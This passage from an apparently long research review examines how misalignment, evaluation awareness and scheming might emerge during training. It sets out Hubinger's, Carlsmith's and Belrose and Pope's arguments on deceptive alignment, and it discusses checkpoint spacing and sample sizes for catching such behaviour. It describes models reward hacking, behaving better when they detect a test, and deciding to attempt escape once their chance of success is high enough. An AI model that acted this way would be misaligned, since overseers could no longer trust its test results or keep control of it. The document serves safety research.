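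OpenAI's results fall between the two. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to reward-hack on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. In separate experiments that rewarded o3-mini for incorrect answers, misalignment and incoherence both grew during training. They therefore reported results from the latest checkpoint that still gave coherent answers, and misalignment might have looked different in later checkpoints.

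Hacking thus seems to be linked to wider misalignment, though the link seems to vary. The sharp rise that Anthropic reported is the strongest evidence that misalignment can spread quickly during realistic training. Even there, the hacking was visible in the model's answers, so a developer who could detect it would have had a warning at the same time as the wider change, if not before.

### Awareness of being tested

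A model may also learn to recognise when someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure this evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, reported in September 2025 that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no training against scheming. These two figures don't show whether the rate rose steadily or jumped near the end of the run.

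*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), who followed the open model OLMo-3 through its stages of training. During pretraining, the model hardly ever mentioned being tested. It did so much more after fine-tuning on example answers, less after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and more again after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that extending the reinforcement learning stage roughly doubled the rate. The rate therefore rose and fell with the kind of training rather than growing steadily with the amount. One measurement per stage can't show whether the rate changed suddenly within a stage.

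A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what it has learned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored better on safety tests without ever mentioning that they might be in one.

A model's growing awareness that it is being tested can distort other measurements of when misalignment appears. When Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned Olmo model that it was being evaluated, its misalignment fell more than when they told it to behave well. They treat the effect as tentative because the samples were small and they tested only two models. If it holds more widely, a misalignment score that levels off or falls late in training could mean either that the model has become better aligned or that it has become better at recognising the test.

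## Whether a preference for simplicity makes deceptive models more or less likely

A model that recognises it is being tested could behave well so that it can gain power or pursue other goals later. Researchers call this scheming, or deceptive alignment. A schemer and a model that shares its designers' aims can give the same answers throughout training, so their scores don't show which one training will produce. If training favours simple solutions, it should favour the simpler of these two models, but researchers disagree about which one that is.

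### The argument that simplicity favours schemers

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the transcript of a talk, Evan Hubinger argues that scheming is the default outcome of machine learning. He compares three kinds of model, all of which do what their designers want in training. One has the intended goal built in. Another has the goal of finding out what the designers want and doing it. The schemer has some other long-term goal and plays along so that it can pursue that goal later. His argument from simplicity has six premises:

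1. A capable model trained on hard and varied tasks will understand the world, including what its designers want and how training works.
2. If such a model has almost any long-term goal, behaving well in training will help it pursue that goal later, so it will score as well as an aligned model.
3. An aligned model's goal has to specify what the designers want, or how to find out, which takes a long description if they want something complicated.
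4. A schemer's goal can be as simple as collecting gold coins for ever, however complicated the designers' aims are.
5. All three kinds of model need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ in complexity mainly because of their goals.
6. Among models that score equally well, training favours those with shorter descriptions.

If all six hold, training will tend to produce schemers once the designers' aims are complicated enough.

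Hubinger also argues from counting, saying that there are many possible schemers and few aligned models. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Steven Byrnes, commenting on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". Suppose 100 bits specify a model, an aligned model needs particular values for 70 of them, and a schemer needs particular values for 60. The remaining bits can take any value, so there are 2³⁰ aligned models and 2⁴⁰ schemers, or 1,024 schemers for each aligned model.

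Hubinger also expresses any advantage schemers have in bits. He says a modest change to training might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, but one of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. He says it is unclear how large the advantage is.

### How much a simpler goal would save

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives the simplicity argument little independent weight. He still estimates a chance of about 25% that standard training would produce a schemer, given a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than a human.

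Carlsmith's first complaint is that people rarely say what they mean by "simple". Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write down what the network does, and that length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that the network uses for the task, because only a limited number are available in training. He also warns against using "simpler" to mean "more probable", which would make it true by definition that training favours simple models.

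Carlsmith gives two reasons why SGD might favour simplicity. If a simpler algorithm needs fewer parameters, the network can use the rest for something else that improves its score. Random parameters also produce simple functions more often than complex ones, so the network may be biased towards simplicity before training begins.

He then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so a schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most about a millionth of the model.

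Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. A schemer and an honest model therefore both need parameters to represent the concept, and the schemer saves parameters only on the part that turns a concept into a goal. This part can be pictured as a pointer to an entry in a list of concepts. If the list has 2⁵⁰ entries, an efficient pointer takes 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's total. Carlsmith doesn't put much trust in this picture, since nobody knows whether networks store goals this way.

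Whether a saving of 50 parameters is negligible depends on why training favours simplicity. If the benefit comes from freeing parameters for other uses, 50 out of a trillion will make almost no difference. But if each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, a difference of 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. In small networks, probability does fall roughly this steeply as complexity increases, but those networks had seven input bits and no goals. It isn't known whether a longer pointer would lower a large model's probability in the same way. Carlsmith's estimate therefore defeats the argument only if training favours simplicity because it frees parameters.

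The argument also implies that if training strongly preferred simple goals and the order of learning didn't matter, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants to maximise hydrogen even though its training was about gold coins. He finds this implausible. Goals connected with training may be easier for the model to adopt, which would avoid this result, but the intended goal would have the same advantage.

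The designers' aims may not be complicated, either. Predicting the next word is a simple objective, so Hubinger thinks pretraining alone is less likely to produce schemers. Some misaligned models also don't scheme, such as one that pursues only a high reward on its current task, or the CoinRun agent that learned to go right. A preference for simple goals could produce one of these instead of a schemer.

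### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to do more reasoning than an aligned model, because it must work out that playing along serves its long-term goal and look for chances to stop playing along. Hubinger accepts that this makes schemers slower, so training that favoured fast algorithms would count against them. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

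Suppose scheming added 20 tokens to every 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The model would use about 2% of its computation for scheming, whereas 50 parameters are 0.000000005% of a trillion. These percentages measure different resources, so comparing them doesn't show which matters more in training. A schemer might also use less computation by behaving well out of habit, without repeating the reasoning on every task. But the more habitual its good behaviour became, the less it would depend on the hidden goal.

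Hubinger doubts that a preference for speed will prevent deceptive models, because developers keep building larger models that do more computation and perform better. He also points to a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data made the worst predictions on new data. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns the size of the whole network, not how many steps of reasoning a network of a given size takes. Hubinger treats size as a measure of computation, while Carlsmith treats the number of parameters an algorithm uses as a measure of its simplicity.

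Developers might be able to make scheming harder. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, making them rely on written reasoning that people can follow, and making real chances to escape difficult to tell from traps. Hubinger is sceptical about written reasoning, since a schemer can write whatever will reassure its overseers. He thinks rewarding short reasoning might make a model behave honestly on easy tasks but still scheme on hard ones.

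### Whether the counting argument proves too much

Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument because the same reasoning implies that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions give the right answers to all the training problems. Nearly all of these functions get most other problems wrong, yet such networks learn to add.

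Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. These bad solutions are often close to good ones, but SGD doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training started among similar solutions and ended on one with 98.5% accuracy.

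Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides the outcomes. Counting each possible goal separately can lead to the conclusion that scheming is nearly certain, while counting only "schemes" and "doesn't scheme" gives a probability of 50%.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that one should count parameter settings, not functions. Far more settings produce a simple function such as addition than a typical function that merely fits the training problems, so the argument no longer predicts that networks fail to generalise. This reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how much of parameter space each kind of model occupies. Nobody has measured this for schemers, so the reply answers the objection but doesn't establish the argument's conclusion.

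Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should give the possibility substantial weight unless we have a specific reason to think training avoids them all. Belrose and Pope object that people once used the same reasoning to wrongly predict overfitting. The looser version gives us reasonable grounds not to dismiss scheming, but it can't support a precise probability.

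Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. They say it would be simpler for a network to memorise its training examples and return a constant for everything else than to behave sensibly on new inputs. This parody is weaker. For the addition task, the 992 memorised answers alone would take about 14,000 bits, while a short program can add any two numbers, so a preference for short descriptions should lead the network to learn to add. A schemer doesn't need a table of memorised answers either, because it can use the same general abilities as an aligned model.

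Their other main objection is to the idea that a model has a separate goal that training could swap for another. They think a model is more likely to learn many habits that apply in different situations, and that a "goal" is just a way of summarising them. Hubinger concedes that real models probably won't divide neatly into knowledge, planning and a goal. If they don't, it is hard to say how many bits a simpler goal would save.

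Even a model with an explicit internal goal might not scheme. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room endlessly, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital. The example shows that searching harder for a high score doesn't necessarily produce strategic behaviour. It is less convincing for a model that developers train to plan over long periods, because training would then reward the planning that scheming requires.

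Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* also gives a low figure, based on four properties a model would need to be deceptively aligned, including goal-directed behaviour. These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25%, because he assumes that the model is goal-directed and understands its situation.

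### Whether a treacherous turn is too sharp to learn

Belrose and Pope also argue that simplicity bias makes scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to make a treacherous turn, switching from good behaviour to bad when it detects subtle signs that it could get away with it. This switch looks like a high-frequency function.

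But a smooth internal rule can produce a sharp change in action. Suppose a model values obeying at 1, a successful escape at 10 and a failed escape at −5. If it estimates its chance of success at p, an escape attempt is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5 on average. At p = 0.39, an attempt is worth 0.85, so the model obeys. At p = 0.41, an attempt is worth 1.15, so the model tries to escape. Both p and the value of an attempt can change smoothly with the input, and only the model's choice changes abruptly.

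The model also doesn't need different rules for training and deployment. A schemer pursues the same long-term goal in both, and its behaviour changes because its opportunities change. The CoinRun agent likewise followed one rule throughout, although it wasn't scheming.

It is also unclear whether the cues that distinguish tests from real use are subtle for the model. Frequency depends on how one represents the inputs, and a model may have an internal feature that clearly separates the two even if the texts look similar to us. Some models do seem to respond to short cues, as when Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned Olmo model that it was being evaluated.

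The frequency argument is more convincing against a model that learns an arbitrary trigger for misbehaving, such as a particular date. If nothing in training rewards that trigger, there is little reason for the network to learn it. The argument is much weaker against a model that works out when to misbehave using planning abilities it learned for other reasons.

Belrose and Pope describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. However, a model that writes out its reasoning can spread a long chain over many tokens, so the limit on what it can do in one pass matters less.

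### Whether early goals persist

The argument so far ignores the order of learning, but Hubinger also considers that the outcome may depend on the path training takes. Early in training, a model picks up simple goals that roughly match the intended one, such as going right when the intended goal is to get the coin. As it learns more about the world, its understanding of what its designers want may become more accurate than its own goals. Training can then improve its performance by making it use that understanding.

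Training could replace the model's early goals with a pointer to what its designers want. Hubinger thinks this is difficult because the pointer must be exactly right. He compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which works only if that thing is its mother. Alternatively, training could extend the early goals into the distant future, which Hubinger considers the shorter path. A model that wants gold coins forever, and understands training, has a reason to do whatever its designers want for now. It can use what it knows about their wishes, so training doesn't have to specify them.

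A third possibility is that training perfects the model's early goals before the model understands that it is in training, so scheming would bring no improvement. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for complicated goals, because improving a goal that already works fairly well helps less than learning more about the world.

Language models may not follow this sequence. During pretraining they learn about machine learning, including how training works, before anyone trains them to carry out tasks, so some of their understanding comes before their goals. This could help a model scheme, but it also means the model already has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness when training begins to shape its goals.

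Hubinger expects a schemer's goal to persist, since a model that plays along scores equally well whatever it ultimately wants. Carlsmith points out that if the score doesn't depend on which long-term goal the model has, training doesn't favour one such goal over another, so the model might drift between them. Training also keeps changing the model to improve its performance, and these changes could affect its goals too if they aren't separate from its abilities. Before the model understands its situation, training will also penalise long-term goals whenever they lead it to give up immediate reward.

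In experiments on simpler systems, what a network learned early in training sometimes persisted and sometimes disappeared. In the mazes that Brown and Young studied, agents continued to value the features they had learned to value in the first stage of training after the second stage. In grokking, by contrast, the network eventually loses its memorised answers. A schemer's goal differs because the model needs some long-term goal as its reason to pretend to cooperate. Weight decay might therefore replace one long-term goal with another that needs smaller parameters, without making the model stop scheming.

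### Whether small updates prevent a sudden change of strategy

SGD changes a model in many small steps, and each step usually has to reduce the loss. This may be an obstacle to scheming, because a model halfway to becoming a schemer may perform no better than one that hasn't started. Carlsmith asks whether a series of small changes, each improving the reward, could turn a model that isn't scheming into one that is.

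Suppose playing along lowers a model's score on its own goal by 1 unit now and raises it by 10 units after 100 steps. If the model discounts future gains by a factor of γ per step, the later gain is worth 10γ¹⁰⁰ now.

| Value of γ | Present value of the later gain | Plays along? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.06 | No |
| 0.97 | 0.48 | No |
| 0.98 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 3.66 | Yes |

Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.98 changes the model's strategy completely, so small updates don't guarantee gradual changes in behaviour. But at 0.95, a slight increase in γ would not change the model's actions or improve its reward, so training would not favour it. The model could cross the threshold only if something else raised γ, such as training on long tasks. If the model chose its actions with some randomness, a higher γ would slightly improve the reward even below the threshold. Training might then progress slowly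 for a long time before the strategy changed quickly, as happens near a saddle point.

A small update can also have a large effect because it can change every parameter at once, and in a large network many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. Changing an image by an amount too small for people to notice can flip a classifier's answer, which shows that networks aren't smooth in every direction.

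DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned fairly abruptly during fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning probably only had to strengthen something the model already represented. A model that had already learned to plan over long periods and to recognise its situation might need similarly little training to start scheming, while a model without these abilities would have to learn them first.

### What recent experiments have tested

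The best recent evidence for the scheming argument's premises concerns a model's understanding of its situation. After some kinds of training, both the OpenAI model and OLMo-3 more often mentioned being tested. These results make it more plausible that capable models will know when they are in training. But the argument also requires a model to understand how training might change its goals, and a model can recognise a test without understanding that.

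The finding that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment fits the claim that training favours whatever is easiest to specify, given what the model already knows. However, the training examples in that research openly rewarded bad advice, while the scheming argument requires a bad goal to arise even though the training examples reward good behaviour.

None of these experiments tests whether almost any long-term goal would lead a model to pretend to comply with training. They also don't show that training would produce the simpler of two goals if both led to the same behaviour. Brown and Young came closest to testing this second claim, but they did not measure simplicity independently.

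A better test would first measure how simple each of two goals is, by training separate copies of a model on each goal and recording how many examples it required. Researchers could then train new copies on tasks that both goals fit equally well, and test each copy in situations where the goals conflict to see which one it had learned. If the copies usually learned the goal that had required fewer examples, that would support the sixth premise. The researchers could repeat the test with one short-term and one long-term goal, but a copy that had learned to scheme might hide its goal in the situations meant to reveal it.

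## Detecting dangerous behaviour as it develops during training

A developer can look for bad behaviour at each checkpoint without knowing which goals training favours. Whether they see it develop depends on how often they test, how many responses they sample, and whether anything inside the model changes before its behaviour does.

### Test spacing and sample size

If a change takes 2,000 steps and the developer tests every 5,000, there is a 40% chance that a single test falls during the change. Otherwise, one test shows the old behaviour and the next shows the new one. To be sure of one test during the change, the developer has to test at least every 2,000 steps. Seeing a trend takes about three tests, which means testing about every 667 steps.

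Saving a checkpoint takes fewer resources than testing it thoroughly, so a developer could save one every 100 steps and go back to them later. If a behaviour is absent at step 20,000 and present at step 25,000, the developer can find when it appeared to within 100 steps by running six more tests, each halving the interval. This search can only be done after the behaviour has appeared, so it gives no warning. It can also mislead if the behaviour comes and goes, as reward hacking did in some runs.

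Outside researchers depend on the checkpoints that developers release. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) point out in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that the OLMo models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The first comes after 4 billion tokens of training, so induction heads have probably formed by then. Pythia was the only public model family they found with checkpoints early enough to study how induction heads form.

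The number of responses matters as much as the spacing. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 responses, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 responses is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 3,000 responses it is about 5%.

| True rate of the behaviour | Chance that 100 responses show it | Chance that 3,000 responses show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Nearly 100% |
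| 1 in 10 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of its responses at four successive checkpoints. A developer who sampled 100 responses at each checkpoint would expect about 0, 0, 1 and 10 bad ones. The behaviour would seem to appear suddenly, although its rate had grown tenfold each time. With 3,000 responses per checkpoint, the expected counts are 0.3, 3, 30 and 300, and the growth is obvious.

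These figures assume that the developer can recognise every bad response. If 1 in 1,000 responses is bad, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three bad responses, but an automatic grader that wrongly flags 1% of good responses would also produce about 30 false alarms. The figures also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true if it can recognise a test.

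Counting harmful responses is not enough to measure very rare behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues that estimates, for each query, how likely the model is to give a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so researchers can use a small sample to estimate the risk across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

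### Tracking internal structure

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages of training without choosing an ability to test beforehand. They used the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity from singular learning theory. To estimate it at a checkpoint, they randomly varied the parameters near their saved values and recorded how much the average loss rose. A small rise indicates a low coefficient.

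They applied this to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and treated each plateau in the coefficient as a boundary between stages. They then searched for changes in the model that matched the stages.

| Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model predicts from pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common longer sequences and begins to use word position |
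| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that record the previous token form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the model benefits from context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The attention heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any measurable sign of the circuit. A developer would want this kind of early warning, but Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished circuit.

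The second experiment gives more reason to worry about relying on average performance. A transformer with about 50,000 parameters learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical problems but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. The coefficient fell over the same period. A developer watching it would have known that something in the model was changing, but not which behaviour was affected.

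Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other random seeds, but they don't claim that other models develop the same way, and they haven't shown that changes in the coefficient cause changes in behaviour. Some stages also remain unexplained. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reuses the five stages and still lists the main changes in the fifth as undetermined.

A later version of the method can reveal structure that researchers did not already suspect. According to Barez and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient separately for each attention head in a two-layer model. Heads with the same role had similar curves over training, and comparing the curves revealed a previously unknown circuit for common token sequences, including sequences with gaps. But estimating the coefficient takes a lot of computation, and researchers have tried this version only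 on toy models.

### Predictions made before the event

Researchers can identify a plateau only after the curve has left it, so the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found describe finished runs. Barez and colleagues say nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. The progress measures for grokking have the same limitation.

The timing of induction heads is easier to predict. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the step at which they begin to form:

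steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

Here B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. With sequences of 1,024 tokens and a batch of 16, induction heads should start to form at about step 2,800, after 46 million tokens. With a batch of 512, they should start at about step 780, after 407 million tokens. Because the larger batch leads to the change in fewer steps but more tokens, a developer needs both the step and token counts to decide where to put the checkpoints. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

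The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates how well the formula works, because both are a number of steps multiplied by B × C, and that shared factor alone raises the correlation. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to runs that had already finished. Still, repeating six of the setups with two more random seeds gave similar timings, and anyone can apply the formula before starting a new run.

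They could also predict from the data whether induction heads would form at all. In 60 small models trained on artificial text, this depended on how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. By their fitted rule, if 10% of tokens repeat an earlier one, the same token has to follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% repeat, it has to follow about 89% of the time.

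In the plotted run, the attention pattern of the induction heads appeared slightly before the model's recall became accurate. But the average rank of the correct token among the model's predictions began to improve at about the same time as the attention pattern appeared. A behavioural test that gave partial credit would therefore have given nearly as much warning as looking inside the model.

Attempts to forecast undesirable behaviour have had mixed results. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2023 attempt to forecast which training passages a large model would memorise. Partly trained checkpoints of the same model gave better predictions than smaller, fully trained models, but the researchers judged the method insufficient, and the problem is still open. Researchers also made a broader prediction, that models would more often memorise passages from late in training. A first experiment found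 no effect, but later studies confirmed the prediction.

On reward hacking, Barez and colleagues cite Abahana and colleagues' 2026 study of models trained on human preferences. The study used a statistical model to predict later hacking from signs such as the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of answers. It scored 0.82, meaning that it ranked a case that led to hacking above one that didn't 82% of the time. A typical detector with this score could still raise many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 checkpoints led to hacking, it might catch 15 of them and wrongly flag about 250 others, so only about 6% of its alarms would be right.

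Some warnings are possible before fine-tuning starts. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Movement along these directions during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in the model's personality. By checking the training data against the same directions, they could flag examples that would produce a trait. The method works only for traits that someone has already named.

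### The case for predicting and intervening

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a general theory of how patterns in the data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. They aim to put methods for inferring this structure on a firm mathematical basis. They also want to learn which patterns in the data produce which structures, a task they call patterning. The results on repeated tokens are a small example of a link between data and structure. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because the model's actions determine what data it learns from next.

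They consider the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents. The comparison supports the value of a theory, but it is not reassuring, because the accidents came before the theory. They answer the objection that networks are too complicated to understand by pointing to interpretable features that researchers have already found in large models. They concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

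Biderman and colleagues make a more practical case. They criticise the habit of training a model, finding a fault and patching it. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the bias in the model. They propose three abilities as signs of progress:

1. Predicting a property of the model before training ends, and ideally before it begins.
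2. Noticing that a run is going wrong and changing its course.
3. Designing a training procedure that reliably produces the properties the developer wants.

Developers can already forecast a model's overall loss from its size and training compute. Biderman and colleagues want to forecast abilities, biases and safety too. They also want to explain these outcomes, since a fitted curve can predict a result without anyone knowing why it holds.

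Biderman and colleagues argue that engineering isn't enough, even though models keep improving, because without a theory of training developers can't anticipate failures, and success at one scale is a limited guide to the next. They reject the objection that training is too complex and random for a theory, because thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with random processes, and even a rough theory can guide decisions. They accept that AI systems could speed up discovery by doing the research themselves, but argue that if nobody understands the research process, people gain neither predictions nor control.

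The last objection is that developers need protection now and can't wait for a science of training. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick fixes are often necessary and say their programme would add to them. They also blame the habit of relying on such fixes for many recurring failures, such as prompts that get around a model's safety training. This seems a fair answer, but it gives little help to a developer releasing a model next month. Most of the successful predictions they describe concern loss or memorisation, not deception.

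Some interventions have worked. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project that removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models didn't acquire the knowledge, and it was difficult to add through later fine-tuning. But changing the data can have side effects. In another study, deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of the information that remained.

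Barez and colleagues outline a procedure for intervening during a training run. The developer chooses a quantity to monitor and sets an acceptable range for it in advance. If the quantity leaves that range, the developer changes the data or the training method, or returns to an earlier checkpoint, and then tests again. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

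### Developers' rules on testing during training

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of three companies' policies, found that they typically provide for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. Early policies based the interval between tests on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post, reports that OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. An earlier Anthropic policy set the interval at a fourfold increase or three months. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* found it unclear whether the three-month limit applied during training or only afterwards.

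*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that testing models at every fourfold increase in compute might not be frequent enough. It noted that the ability to learn from context had emerged over a fivefold increase, so another risky change might need only a threefold increase or less.

The companies' current documents put more emphasis on deployment and reporting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. Under the new framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, of models it uses internally that might circumvent oversight. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for the timing, publication and external review of its Risk Reports.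 A report can describe how a behaviour developed only if the company tested enough checkpoints during training.

The older rules are specific enough to compare with measured transitions. If model size and batch size are fixed, compute grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The table shows the chance that at least one test falls inside each transition if the testing schedule starts at a random point.

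| Change | Testing at every doubling | Testing at every fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads, steps 6,500–8,500 | 39% | 19% |
| Induction heads, steps 8,500–17,000 | 100% | 50% |
| An invented change, steps 500,000–502,000 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Both rules work much better for early changes than for late ones. With a test at every doubling, the last gap between tests can cover half of the run. Both rules can also miss changes during fine-tuning, because it adds so little compute. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples of insecure code, and neither rule would have required a test during that run.

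Most of the measured transitions were in small models. The language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied had 3 million parameters, and the largest that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves had 350 million. Aoyama and colleagues found that size doesn't affect when induction heads form, which is encouraging, but induction heads help with almost any text. A behaviour such as deceiving an overseer would be useful in far fewer training examples, and we can't tell from these experiments when it would begin in a large model or how long the change would take.
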